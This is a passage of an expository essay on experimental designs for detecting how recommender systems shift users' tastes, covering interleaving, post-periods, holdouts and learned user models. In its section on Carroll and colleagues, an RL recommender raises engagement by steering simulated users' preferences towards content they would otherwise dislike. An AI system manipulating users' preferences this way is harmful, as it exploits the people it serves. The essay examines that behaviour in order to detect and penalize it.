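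In an interleaved test, each reader's clicks are split between the rankers, with about 5.1 going to B and 5.0 to A. This gap is half as large as in an A/B test, but heavy readers click more on both rankers' stories, so differences in how much people read cancel out. The remaining variation comes from chance in which story each click lands on. If clicks are independent, the difference between a reader's two click counts has a variance of about 10, compared with 100 for each person's clicks in an A/B test, and about 8,000 people are enough.

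Interleaving also lets the user choose between the two rankers' items directly. Someone who opens a food delivery app hungry may well order dinner whichever ranker she gets, so an A/B test would record an order in either group. If she orders from a mixed list, the test records which ranker supplied the restaurant she chose. *Theoretical Analysis on the Efficiency of Interleaved Comparisons* (2023) finds that interleaving is more efficient than A/B testing when whether people leave a list depends on how relevant its items are.

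Published comparisons report that interleaving is much more sensitive than A/B testing. Zhang and colleagues report that interleaving at Airbnb needs about a fiftieth of the traffic of an A/B test for similar statistical power. When they tried a ranker that moved a random listing to the top of the results, the A/B test took weeks to conclude, whereas interleaving showed the harm to bookings within a day on a fraction of the traffic. Amazon's work on balanced interleaving reports a 60-fold gain in sensitivity. At the delivery company DoorDash, Knapik and Sajin (2024), in *How DoorDash is pushing experimentation boundaries with interleaving designs*, measured an average gain of 67-fold over five experiments. The gain rose to 384-fold when they discarded showings that nobody engaged with and cases in which the rankers barely disagreed. A table in the same post lists Netflix's gain as about 100-fold.

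A sensitive test can still give the wrong answer. Chapelle, Joachims and colleagues (2012), in *Large Scale Validation and Analysis of Interleaved Search Evaluation*, assembled evidence on the method's reliability and efficiency, including data from two major commercial search engines, but Zhang and colleagues note that the work did not discuss agreement with A/B tests. Airbnb's engineers therefore matched 29 interleaving experiments with later A/B tests of the same or nearly the same ranker. The two methods agreed on the direction of the effect in 82% of the pairs, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.6. With only 29 pairs, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between 65% and 92%.

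In one case where interleaving disagreed with an A/B test, the new ranker had moved some listings up to serve a goal other than bookings. People who saw only the new ranker's results booked as often as before. When interleaving showed both rankers' listings together, people chose the old ranker's more bookable ones, and the new ranker lost heavily. Interleaving measures a choice between two rankers' listings, which people don't face in ordinary use.

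### Why a change in taste disappears

Every user in an interleaved test has the same kind of history, a mixture of both rankers. In the earlier notation, with A as version 0 and B as version 1, let *S*ₘ and *U*ₘ be the system's picture of the user and the user's preferences after some weeks of the mixed feed. The comparison is then roughly

$$Y(1, S_m, U_m) - Y(0, S_m, U_m)$$

Both terms contain the same preferences, so the difference between them leaves out the user-learning effect. Any change in taste that raises clicks on both rankers' items equally cancels out, as does a heavy reader's tendency to click more. A change that helps one ranker more alters the score, but it looks the same as that ranker being better. Knapik and Sajin accept this limitation, writing that by showing people several alternatives, "we forgo our ability to measure long-term effects".

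Consider two news rankers, A and B, where 10% of A's stories and 50% of B's are sensational. At first, readers click on 10% of ordinary stories and 8% of sensational ones. Suppose also that readers acquire a taste for sensational stories as they see more of them, so that after six weeks the click rate on these stories has risen by two percentage points for every 10% of the feed they made up. An interleaved feed is 30% sensational, so the rate rises from 8% to 14%. The table gives the resulting click rates on each ranker's stories.

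| | A's stories | B's stories |
|---|---|---|
| First day, interleaved | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| Week six, interleaved | 10.4% | 12.0% |
| Week six, separate groups | 10.0% | 14.0% |

On the first day A wins about 52% of lists that get a single click. By week six B wins about 54%, and with 10,000 such lists *z* would be about 7. An engineer who ran the test in week six would correctly conclude that readers prefer B, but they prefer it only because the test showed them B's stories for six weeks. A's clicks have risen as well, because A carries a few sensational stories and readers have developed a taste for them, mostly because of B.

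The engineer could plot the results week by week and would see the lead switch from one system to the other. But as with the January and June comparison, outside events or better personalization could produce the same plot. To rule them out, the engineer would need separate groups of readers who had only A or only B, which the interleaved test doesn't include. After six weeks, readers who had only B would click on 18% of sensational stories, and readers who had only A would click on 10%.

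The example assumes that exposure makes users like something more, but it can also make them like it less. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, industry researchers Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) describe a Facebook experiment that removed several quality terms, including the clickbait penalty, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube ranked "tabloid-style" videos lower and lost 0.5% of watch time in the first three weeks. By three months, watch time had recovered and exceeded that of a comparison group. The researchers say such reversals are rare but more common for changes to content quality.

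Interleaving would also handle these cases badly. If B's clickbait leads people to open the app less often, both rankers lose visits, and B can still win most of the lists that people do see.

### Giving users separate histories first

One possible fix is to randomly assign readers to two groups, keep each group on a different ranker for six weeks, and then show both groups interleaved lists for a day or two. This is a form of post-period test, in which groups with different histories get the same treatment. In the example, readers who had used A would click equally often on both rankers' stories, so B would win 50% of their one-click lists, compared with 56.5% among readers who had used B. With 1,000 decided lists in each group, that gap is nearly three standard errors. Detecting a shift in taste a tenth as large would take about 100,000 lists per group, which is still modest for a large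 platform.

The rankers must ignore personal history during the interleaved phase, or the difference between the groups will include a personalization effect. The phase must also be short, because both groups are now getting the same mixture and their tastes will start to converge. However, the first few lists may be misleading, because readers coming from A are seeing B's stories for the first time and may click on them out of curiosity. Random slots could serve as probes for both groups instead, and would measure interest in sensational stories directly. A team draft does cancel differences in how active people are, which makes it sensitive to a change in relative taste, but it would therefore miss readers who had grown tired of news altogether.

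An ordinary interleaved test gives some readers more of B's stories than others by chance. Checking whether those readers later favour B would be a simpler repair, but the differences in exposure are very small. Suppose each reader sees 300 five-story lists, with one coin flip per list, and B supplies three stories when it goes first and two when it doesn't. If the analyst splits readers into halves by how often B went first, B supplied about 50.5% of the stories in one half and 49.5% in the other. Under the example's rule, the halves' click rates on sensational stories would differ by less than 0.1 points, compared with 8 points between readers who had only one ranker each. Detecting the smaller difference would take more than 10,000 times as many people as detecting the larger one.

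A platform could create more variation by drawing 20% of the stories from B for some readers and 80% for others. The difference in click rates would then be 4.8 points. But the platform would have to keep each reader on the same mixture for weeks, so this would amount to a long experiment with interleaved lists.

The published accounts from Airbnb, DoorDash and GESIS describe neither repair. Zhang and colleagues come closest. They checked for carryover, the influence of one experiment on the next, and report finding none when they ran experiments back to back. But they give no figures, and they were concerned with whether old group assignments distort new comparisons. Flipping a coin for each search prevents one ranker from always going first, but it doesn't undo a taste that someone brings from an earlier experiment. Airbnb is also an unpromising place to look for acquired tastes, since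 its users generally travel only about twice a year.

The same engineers use another method, called counterfactual evaluation, that may be more useful here. Airbnb runs both rankers on every search but shows each person results from only one, so nobody sees a mixed list. Each person stays with the same ranker throughout the experiment. The analysis credits a ranker when it placed the booked listing higher than the other ranker did. Depending on the metric, this was 15 to 100 times as sensitive as an A/B test. However, both rankers use the same live record of the user's clicks, so a ranker that uses that record better can benefit from engagement the other one produced. This is also a problem for measuring taste. If Airbnb ran such a test for months, it would have two groups of people with separate histories, and it could then show both groups the same results and compare what they chose.

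## The case for long experiments built to detect user change

Google's search advertising team has run tests much like the one Airbnb could run. Two groups of users spend months with different versions of the system, and then both get the same version. The team wanted to know whether people become less willing to click on ads over time (*ads blindness*) or more willing (*ads sightedness*). In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang credit their progress to "better experimental design, rather than fancy modeling".

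In a long A/B test, the gap between the groups combines the gradual change in users with the immediate effect of the new version. The immediate effect is usually much larger, and it varies with the season and with updates to other parts of the system. The team found it basically impossible to correct for this variation with a model, because many outside factors might matter, only a few interact with the new version, and nobody knows in advance which ones. Because the change in users is small, the estimate of it would depend heavily on the model's assumptions.

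### The post-period

Imagine a search engine that tests a version with more ads on each page. The table shows the share of ads that people click in three randomly chosen groups.

| Group | Day 1 | Day 90 | Day 91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version throughout | 5.0% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| New version for 90 days, then old | 4.0% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| New version on day 90 only | 5.0% | 4.2% | 5.2% |

An ordinary A/B test compares the first two rows. The gap is 1.0 percentage points on day 1 and 1.5 on day 90. The extra half point might mean that people have learned to ignore ads, or that crowded pages do worse at that time of year.

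The final phase, the *post-period*, begins on day 91, when the second group goes back to the old version after 90 days of seeing more ads. Both groups now see the same kind of page, but the second group clicks on 4.7% of the ads and the first group on 5.2%. People were assigned to the groups at random, so the difference of half a percentage point must come from what happened during those 90 days. Engineers call a comparison of two groups that get the same treatment an A/A test, and normally use it to find faults in their experiment software. Google also runs one before the experiment to check that the groups start out alike.

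The main drawback of the post-period is that it gives no results until the treatment ends, which can take several months.

### Cookie-cookie-day

The group in the third row of the table makes the wait unnecessary. On day 90, after three months with the ordinary page, its members see the crowded page for one day. They click on 4.2% of the ads, compared with 3.7% among people who have had the crowded page all along. Both groups see the same page on the same day, so the season affects them equally, and the difference is again half a percentage point.

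Google recognizes browsers by cookies, small files that a website stores on a visitor's device. In the *cookie* experiment, each cookie keeps the new version for months. In the *cookie-day* experiment, Google draws a fresh set of cookies every day to get the new version for that day, from a large pool that otherwise gets the old version. The *cookie-cookie-day* design can compare the two groups every day, so it tracks the change in users as it happens.

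Cookies are unreliable for following people over months, because someone who deletes them returns as a new visitor and may land in a different group. Microsoft's *Novelty and Primacy* recommends keeping only the cookies that were present at the start, although people who never delete cookies may not be typical. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* lists unstable cookies among the main problems with long tests, along with survivorship bias, which arises when the people who remain differ from those who left. Hohnhold and colleagues considered whether oddities of long-lived cookies could explain their results and thought it unlikely, because the quality of the ads predicted how clicking changed. They also checked that stronger treatments had larger effects.

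LinkedIn avoids the cookie problem because its members log in. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) varied the minimum gap between ads in the mobile feed, which was normally six posts. For each gap from three to nine posts, about a million members kept the same gap for roughly three months. A second group of about 50 million had a 0.42% chance of getting the test gap in each session and otherwise saw the normal feed. This group would produce about as many test sessions as 210,000 members who always had the test gap.

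Members who saw more ads became less likely to click on them, and members who saw fewer became more likely to. These changes were much smaller than the immediate effects, and most had not levelled off after three months. Daily visitors settled quickly, while infrequent visitors changed more gradually. Yan and colleagues found no measurable long-term change in the total number of interactions with the feed, but they did find some change in the number of people who interacted at all. Heavy users account for most interactions, so the total did not reveal the change among people who use LinkedIn less.

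### What Google learned about ads

Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number of ads and to the way Google ranks them. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. The curves fitted an exponential reasonably well:

$$L(t) = L_\infty\big(1 - e^{-\beta t}\big)$$

*L*(*t*) is the change in willingness to click after *t* days, *L*∞ is the level at which it would settle, and β is the speed of learning. *L*∞ depended on the quality of the ads each group had seen, but β was the same for all ten changes.

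Such a curve shows why short tests can miss most of the change. Participants in an industry workshop reported by Sigerson and colleagues said that changes to a social feed can take about a month to reach half of their long-term effect on daily users. At that rate, a two-week test would capture about 28% of the final effect and a three-month test about 88%. A fitted curve can estimate the rest if users follow it. But the rate differs widely between services. Sigerson and colleagues also cite a multi-year experiment at the music service Pandora, where changing the number of ads could have more than twice as large an effect after one year as after two months. On an exponential curve, that implies a half-life of more than about two months.

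Google's studies usually lasted about three months, so the team had only a few results from which to build a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measurements. The model worked for a fairly broad class of changes to the ads system, but changes to the look of the page were much harder to predict. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, found that blindness and sightedness depend on the quality of the ads people have previously seen or clicked, including the quality of the page behind the ad. So people seem to learn what to expect from Google's ads, which is quite different from a change in their preferences.

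Because of these findings, Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to give more weight to whether people are satisfied after they click. It also cut the number of ads in its mobile search results by about 50% over two years, although short tests had pointed towards showing more. Hohnhold and colleagues say the cut was good for both users and revenue.

In internal slides disclosed in a US antitrust case, Google (2023) describes a similar episode, in which a set of changes called Melting Pot sharply reduced the number of ads. Revenue per thousand searches fell steeply, then recovered after several weeks, and total revenue recovered after several months. According to the slides, users also learned to search about 0.4% more. The timing is consistent with users gradually becoming more willing to click on ads, but advertisers may also have changed their bids, and revenue alone can't separate the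 two effects.

Many companies would question whether such long tests are worthwhile. In 95% of 200 Netflix A/B tests that Sigerson and colleagues cite, the launch decision would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. That is reassuring for a product manager but much less informative about users, because an effect can double or halve without changing the decision. Sigerson and colleagues also found that at least seven platforms run some experiments on a single feature for three months or more.

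Extra days also add less precision than the same amount of independent data would, because people tend to behave similarly from one day to the next. A 14-day test would give a confidence interval 73% narrower than a one-day test if each day's data were independent, but only 27% narrower if a person's behaviour on any two days had a correlation of 0.5. A long test gives users time to change, but it still needs a lot of users to measure a small change.

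### When the system learns as well

The cookie-cookie-day design works if the two groups differ only in what their members have learned. In a personalized system, they also differ in what the system has learned about them. In the notation of the three-part decomposition, the comparison gives

$$Y(1, S_1, U_1) - Y(1, S_0, U_0)$$

which is the user-learning effect plus the personalization effect. In the earlier example, where these were −3.0 and 1.0 minutes a day, it would give −2.0. The post-period has the same problem, because going back to the old version does not erase what the system has stored.

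Munro and colleagues raise this objection. In their film example, the groups' watch rates of 20% and 10% suggest that users have learned something, although no user has changed. Such rates could arise if a streaming service added a new catalogue and half of its users liked only the comedies while the other half liked only the dramas. Everyone watches 20% of the recommended films of the kind they like and none of the others. For people who have had the catalogue for one day, the service has to guess, so half of its recommendations are the wrong kind and they watch 10%. For people who have had it for months, the service recommends only the kind they like, and they watch 20%. The cookie-cookie-day estimate of user learning is therefore ten percentage points, although the true figure is zero.

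The three fixes, Switch, Freeze and Clustered, all change the personalization so that the compared users differ in history but not in the information available to the system.

In the *Freeze* design, the service stops updating its model of the users in the experiment, so its recommendations remain guesses for everybody. Both groups watch 10%, and the false sign of learning disappears. The drawback is that users get stale recommendations for months. The design also assumes that people learn the same things from a frozen system as from a live one, which may be roughly true of ads blindness but is doubtful for tastes. A live system would show drama fans far more drama, which may be what changes their tastes.

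With *Switch*, the service uses a picture built from the other history. For example, it could choose a one-day user's films using its picture of a similar long-term user. If the match is good, both groups watch 20% and the difference is again zero. The design therefore assumes that a borrowed picture fits as well as the user's own would have. If the service borrowed pictures at random, half of the one-day users would get the wrong kind of film, their rate would drop back to 10% and the bias would return. Some people would get poor recommendations, and a firm might hesitate to use one person's history to choose another person's films.

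In a *Clustered* design, the service keeps one shared picture of preferences for each group of similar users. Most of a cluster can have the new catalogue for months, so that the shared picture adapts, while a few members keep the old one. When those few see the new catalogue, the picture already reflects their cluster's tastes, and everyone watches 20%. This works if the members are alike and no single person's behaviour changes the shared picture much. Recommendations become somewhat less accurate for everyone because they are based on the group's preferences rather than each individual's.

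In simulations, these designs recovered the effects that Munro and colleagues had built in. Munro and colleagues also report evidence of bias in Google's ads system, so the problem also occurs outside simulated film catalogues.

This probably does not overturn the main finding about ads blindness. More ads produce more data on what each person clicks, which should help a system choose better ads and increase clicks. Google found that clicks went down, so if personalization biased that result, it may well have made blindness look smaller than it was. In a study of taste, however, personalization could be mistaken for a change in the user, because better targeting and a growing taste both lead her to watch more of what a recommender shows her.

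### Microsoft's shortcut

Most firms are reluctant to rebuild their experiment software for a test that only some changes need. *Novelty and Primacy* therefore estimates user learning from an ordinary A/B test. It takes the change over time in the treated group and subtracts the change over the same period in the control group:

$$\hat\delta_t = (T_t - T_1) - (C_t - C_1)$$

*T* and *C* are the average outcomes of the treated and control groups, measured on day *t* and day 1. For the search engine in the table, this gives (3.7 − 4.0) − (5.2 − 5.0) = −0.5 points, the same result as the other two designs.

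The three agree because the immediate effect of the crowded page was 1.0 points on both days. If the season had raised it to 1.3 points by day 90, the long-treated group would have clicked on 3.4% of ads and the one-day group on 3.9%. Cookie-cookie-day would still give −0.5, but Microsoft's estimator would give −0.8. *Novelty and Primacy* acknowledges this weakness and argues that seasonal shifts large enough to matter are rare. Hohnhold and colleagues found otherwise with search ads, where even small changes in the immediate effect could overshadow the learning they wanted to measure.

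In return, Microsoft's estimator is more precise. The Microsoft researchers compared it with a variant of cookie-cookie-day that splits users into many groups and moves one group to the new version in each period. If a person's behaviour in two periods has a correlation of 0.5, the estimate from a 14-group design has seven times the variance of Microsoft's for the same number of users. In a simulated 14-day test with a true learning speed of 0.33, Microsoft's estimator gave 0.34 with a standard error of 0.05. The cookie-cookie-day variant gave 0.58 with a standard error of 2.1, too imprecise to be useful.

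The estimator did well in a test on the msn.com home page. Microsoft replaced a button for Outlook.com with one that opened its Mail app, and clicks on the button rose by 28%. The increase shrank day by day, and the estimator detected a decline in the effect on total clicks across the page (*p* = 0.008). The researchers believe that people had clicked expecting their usual email site and gradually learned that the button had changed. They stopped the test early to avoid annoying more users.

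Their second example is less convincing. After an update, an application showed some users a special page the first time they opened it, while others saw the regular page with a notice in the corner. Views of the regular page fell by 5.1% over the first three days, but by the third week the difference was no longer significant. The estimator counts this change as user learning. But the effect would have faded even if nobody had learned anything, because each user opens an updated application for the first time only once, and every later launch was the same for both groups.

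Personalization causes the same problem here as in cookie-cookie-day. If the new version lets the system learn more about its users, the treated group's outcomes will also drift for that reason, and the subtraction won't remove that drift.

Researchers at Huawei have since combined the two approaches in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026). People usually enter a test on different days. Those who joined on days 3 and 10 differ by a week of exposure, as do those who joined on days 4 and 11. The method averages all such comparisons, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In 100 simulations that used 14 days of real clicks from 41,768 people, its average confidence interval was half as wide as with cookie-cookie-day and about a third as wide as with Microsoft's estimator. Microsoft's estimator did worst in this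 setting partly because it excluded everyone who joined after the first day.

Simionato and colleagues also show how easily a test can miss the people who leave. They simulated a streaming service in which ads between streams drove some users away. Clicks per active user rose by 0.32 in the first week, and the estimated long-term effect was close to zero (0.02). A company that looked only at active users would have seen a short-term gain and no lasting harm. When the researchers included the clicks lost from people who had left, the estimated total over users' remaining time with the service fell by 0.70. A post-period also misses people who have left, and so do random probes.

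### Groups that companies hold back for years

A *holdout* is a random group of users whom a company keeps away from a feature or system for a long time. Facebook has one of the longest-running holdouts. Since 2013 it has assigned a random share of new accounts to a group that sees almost no ads, and in 2022 this group made up 0.5% of its 2.9 billion users. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, used it to estimate how much worse off ads make the people who see them. Several of the researchers worked for Facebook's parent company, Meta, which maintains the group to check that its systems run as expected. In slides of the same title, Collis says the researchers "stumbled upon" the experiment.

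The researchers surveyed 53,166 people in 13 countries and made each of them one offer of money, between $5 and $100 in the US, to give up Facebook for a month. Each choice had a 2% chance of being carried out, so people had a reason to answer honestly. The median person in the no-ads group would have needed $31.95, and the median person who saw ads $31.04. The difference is not statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval runs from $3.06 less for people with ads to $1.25 more. People who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. The researchers suggest that ads may lead people off the site, and they regard time spent as a poor guide to how much people value Facebook.

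The result measures the total effect of ads, so it doesn't show whether years of ads changed anyone. Each group answered the survey while still using its own version of Facebook, with or without ads. Ads might have annoyed people at first and bothered them less as they got used to them, or they might never have mattered much, and the survey results would look the same. Facebook could distinguish these cases with a post-period, showing both groups the same ads for a week to see whether people with years of exposure ignore more of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not do this, and participants from the no-ads group would no longer be unexposed to ads afterward. The survey also covered only people who had used Facebook in the previous month, so it omits anyone the ads had driven away.

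Twitter's holdout is more relevant to users' tastes. When the company began to personalize its home timeline in 2016, it excluded a random 1% of all users, who continued to see posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2022) reports that this group included nearly two million daily active accounts. The study compares the group with a sample of 4% of the other accounts to measure how much different political groups gain from personalization. It therefore measures what the algorithm shows people and does not test whether several years of the algorithm changed what they want to see.

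Twitter could have used the same two groups to answer that second question, but it would have had to show both groups the same posts, chosen without regard to their follow lists or histories. If it had only switched everyone to the newest-first timeline for a week, people would still have seen different posts, because years of personalization may have influenced whom they followed.

Other companies keep some users on an old system for shorter periods. *KuaFu* (2026) describes a new way for a recommender to summarize each shopper's past behaviour. After the launch, the company kept 5% of visitors on the old method for another ten months, and sales were 1.37% higher among everyone else. The new method changes the information the system has about people, so most of that gain presumably comes from personalization. But ten months of different recommendations could also have changed what people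 buy, and a single comparison of sales can't show how much.

Netflix periodically withholds all recent personalization improvements from a small fraction of its members. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) uses one such test, which covers every change made to the algorithms during the experiment in 2025. The test is a good measure of a year's engineering, but the treatment changed along the way, so someone in the treated group had one recommender in the spring and a slightly different one in the autumn. Sigerson and colleagues say that the treatment changes in many long experiments, and that an algorithm keeps changing even when engineers leave it alone, because it trains on new data. If such a test revealed a shift in taste, it would be hard to tell which version had caused it.

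### How much of this is exploration traffic

Some of these experiments already contain traffic very close to exploration traffic. At LinkedIn, each session in the large group had a 0.42% chance of getting a different ad setting, regardless of the member. LinkedIn knew that probability exactly, and many logs lack this propensity. Google's cookie-day group is similar, with a new draw each day instead of each session. In both cases, brief random variation shows how people with an ordinary history respond to something new.

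The other half of each comparison comes from a separate experiment. LinkedIn, with its fixed groups, and Facebook, with its no-ads group, assigned each person at random once and then kept their treatment the same for months or years. A system that explores at random from one showing to the next does not produce such histories. A company has to decide to create them, accept that some people may get a worse service, and keep the groups separate even though they may share a model.

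Random slots could still improve the long experiments. Used as probes in a post-period, they would avoid much of the personalization effect without Freeze, Switch or Clustered. If each person saw one random slot, groups the size of LinkedIn's fixed groups would supply the million probes per group in the earlier calculation. The published accounts from Google, LinkedIn and Facebook do not describe this combination, but a platform that already fills some slots at random would only have to add the long-term assignment.

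## The case for predicting preference shifts with a learned user model

A long experiment can detect a change in people's tastes only after the system has caused it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose predicting such changes before a company deploys a new policy. They train a model of users on existing logs, simulate how users would respond to the new policy, and compare the predicted changes with changes they consider acceptable. They tested the method only on simulated users.

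### Inferring preferences from choices

The method represents each item as a vector *x*, a list of numbers describing its characteristics, and a user's preferences at time *t* as a vector *u*ₜ of the same length. The item's value to the user is the dot product *u*ₜ·*x*, which is high when the item has the characteristics she likes. In the simulation, every vector is a direction on a circle, and the value is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preferences. An item that matches her preferences exactly has a value of 1, one 60 degrees away has a value of 0.5, and one in the opposite direction has a value of −1.

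Logs record what people choose but not *u*ₜ, so Carroll and colleagues assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices. They use the conditional logit model, a standard tool in economics:

$$P(x \mid s_t, u_t) = \frac{e^{\beta\, u_t \cdot x}}{\sum_{x' \in s_t} e^{\beta\, u_t \cdot x'}}$$

Here *s*ₜ is the slate, the set of items on offer, and β describes how consistently the user picks what she values most. If a slate holds one video worth 1 and another worth 0.5, she picks the better one 62% of the time when β is 1 and 88% of the time when β is 4.

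A neural network learns the rest from the logs. At each step it takes the user's past slates and choices and outputs a probability distribution over her current preferences. The choice rule turns this distribution into a prediction of what she will pick from the next slate, and training adjusts the network to make her actual picks more likely. Carroll and colleagues therefore don't have to specify how preferences change, whereas Krueger and colleagues did specify this for their toy news site.

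To assess a new policy, an engineer starts with a real user's history and lets the policy choose the next slate. The network estimates the user's preferences, and the program draws a simulated choice from the predicted probabilities. It adds that choice to the history and repeats the process up to the chosen horizon. The average of many runs is a forecast of the user's preferences.

These forecasts start with people the old policy has already influenced. Carroll and colleagues therefore add a version that estimates a user's original preferences from her later choices, then simulates how those preferences would have developed under another policy from the beginning. In the imaginary video app, where everyone had spent five months with the same policy, this simulation could substitute for the missing comparison group. However, this version was somewhat less accurate than the ordinary forecasts.

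### Why varied logs matter

A new policy will produce histories unlike those in the training data. Suppose the old policy showed political videos only to people who already sought them out. The log then contains no information about how other people's tastes develop when such videos fill their feeds, and the network has to extrapolate. Importance weighting also fails when the log lacks the relevant histories, but we can use the weights to check how much of the new policy's behaviour the log covers, whereas a network produces a forecast whether or not the log covers that behaviour.

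Carroll and colleagues are hopeful that the forecasts will hold up if the logs come from many different policies, which they think is likely in practice. By the same reasoning, exploration traffic should help, because it shows people things the system wouldn't otherwise choose.

Their own training data contained far more randomness than a real log would. In half of the simulated histories, the recommender drew each slate at random from 72 types, most of them dominated by one kind of content. In the other half, it showed an even mix of all content 80% of the time and a random one of the 72 types the other 20%. No slate depended on what the user had chosen before. In the Kuaishou data that Gao and colleagues released, random videos made up less than 1% of what people saw.

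### Safe shifts

Any recommender changes its users somewhat, so a forecast needs a standard of comparison. Carroll and colleagues do not try to define a good change. They choose a few courses of change that they trust not to be especially harmful, which they call *safe shifts*, and flag any policy whose effects differ greatly from them. Their formula compares what the chosen items are worth to the user under her new preferences with what they would have been worth under the safe shift:

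$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\,x_t \cdot u_t^{\pi} - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\,\big]$$

Here *x*ₜ is the item she picks under policy π, and the two versions of *u*ₜ are her preferences under π and under the safe shift.

The simplest definition of a safe shift is no change at all, which makes the user's initial preferences the baseline. Carroll and colleagues call this "very crude", because people's tastes change anyway and a system shouldn't try to freeze them. Their other baseline, which they call natural preference shifts, is the preferences the user would have developed with a random recommender. Ideally, they would like to know how her tastes would develop if she could see all the content and had full control over the process. A random recommender approximates this by removing the policy's influence over what she sees, but it still influences her by showing more of whatever is common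 in the catalogue. A company could measure this baseline by filling some real feeds at random, but Carroll and colleagues estimate it with their model.

Suppose a user's preferences start at 130 degrees, a policy moves them to 270 degrees, and she now picks videos there. Each video is worth 1 to her but would have been worth −0.77 under her initial preferences, so it adds 1.77 to *D*. If a random recommender would have moved her preferences to 80 degrees instead, each video would have been worth −0.98 under those preferences, so it adds 1.98 to *D* when they are the baseline.

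Although *D* is called a distance, it does not measure how far preferences have moved. If the user's preferences had moved from 130 to 190 degrees but she picked videos at 160, the videos would suit her old and new preferences equally well, and *D* would be zero. *D* is better at detecting systems that benefit from a change in taste than at measuring the change.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses a similar comparison to limit preference shifts. It measures how far preferences diverge from what they would be under a reference policy, and limits the divergence both at each step and in total. It adds that the right reference depends on a person's culture and stage of development.

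### What the simulation found

The simulated users start with preferences near 130 degrees and gradually adopt ones that are easier to satisfy with the content they expect to see. Carroll and colleagues adapted this behaviour from an economic theory of chosen preferences. They also made users choose more consistently in some parts of the circle, with β equal to 4 at 270 degrees and 1 at 80 degrees. Under the choice rule, a user offered an even mix of all content would get an average value of about 0.86 per choice at 270 degrees and 0.45 at 80 degrees. A system that maximizes long-run engagement can therefore gain by moving users towards 270 degrees. With a random recommender, users drift towards 80 degrees.

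Carroll and colleagues generated 10,000 histories of ten choices each and used 7,500 of them to train the networks. They compared several recommenders. A myopic one maximizes the value of the next choice, while one trained by reinforcement learning (RL) maximizes the total over the whole sequence. A penalized RL system gives equal weight to an item's value under the user's current preferences, her initial preferences and the preferences she would have under a random recommender. The table shows the average totals over 1,000 simulated histories.

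| System | Engagement (current preferences) | Value under initial preferences | Value under random-recommender preferences | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Penalized RL | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary RL system produced 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but with content that people would have valued little or disliked under either baseline. The penalized system had a far higher combined score, which is unsurprising because Carroll and colleagues trained it to maximize that score. They describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement was 30% lower than with ordinary RL, a drop few companies would easily accept.

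Carroll and colleagues got these results using the true rules that govern the simulated users. A company would have only the learned model, so the researchers also trained recommenders on that model and used it to compute the scores.

| System | True combined score | Score from the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| RL, trained on the true users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Penalized RL, trained on the true users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
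| RL, trained on the model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalized RL, trained on the model | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The model scored both unpenalized systems much too high. For the system in the first row, it estimated a value of 2.05 under random-recommender preferences, when the true value was −1.09. It still ranked each penalized system above its unpenalized counterpart, which Carroll and colleagues regard as the important result. But it ranked the two penalized systems in the wrong order, placing the one trained on the model itself first. An engineer could use such a model to choose between very different systems, but not to decide whether one is acceptable. A company that required a score of at least 7 would have approved the system in the third row, whose true score was 3.36.

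The model predicted more accurately how tastes would develop under a random recommender. This was an easier test, because about 40% of the slates in its training data had the same even mix that the random recommender shows.

The environment also favours the method. Carroll and colleagues designed it so that an RL system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and they say not all real settings will have this property. Users have to pick something from every slate, so they can't respond to a bad feed by leaving.

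### The assumed choice rule

The method's main weakness is that it depends on an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. Suppose a user picks the better of two videos 62% of the time in January and 88% of the time in June. Her preferences may be unchanged and she may have become more decisive, with β rising from 1 to 4. Or β may still be 1 and her preference for the better video may have become four times as strong. Both explanations fit her choices equally well, so whether we infer a change in preference depends on the rule we assume.

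Carroll and colleagues tested the method with a rule that had the wrong values of β. The estimates stayed close to the best achievable when the error was moderate and got worse when it was larger. A wrong rule also predicted choices less accurately, so engineers could compare several rules and keep the one that predicts best. This wouldn't help in the example above, where both explanations predict the same choices. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different beliefs about preferences can imply identical behaviour, but say this caused no trouble in their experiments, where they restricted the form of the network's estimates.

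They reply that some assumption is almost unavoidable. Standard methods for learning the choice rule and the preference changes together require the changes to be linear and the number of hidden variables to be known. They expect neither condition to hold for real people. They also note that earlier work on preference shifts assumed the whole process, including how preferences change. Even if the form of the changes is known, recovering someone's initial preferences requires further conditions. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) gives such conditions for one mathematical model, but leaves the analysis of noisy responses to later work.

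One alternative is to predict only behaviour and make no claim about hidden preferences. Carroll and colleagues mention this option but are reluctant to give up modelling preferences. It looks more attractive on a platform with slots filled at random, because the platform could check a model's forecast of how people will respond to random cooking clips in June without assuming any choice rule.

On a real platform, the rule would also have to account for features of the content. Chang and Montazer (2026), in *Mend the Measurement Gap*, note that the same watch time can mean different things for a short video and a long one. Their model for YouTube Shorts separates a viewer's hidden preference from the predictable effects of video length, session context and how much that viewer tends to watch. In live tests, it raised a main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%. This suggests such models can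 estimate current preferences well enough to be useful, though the tests did not examine whether preferences changed.

### Assuming how preferences change

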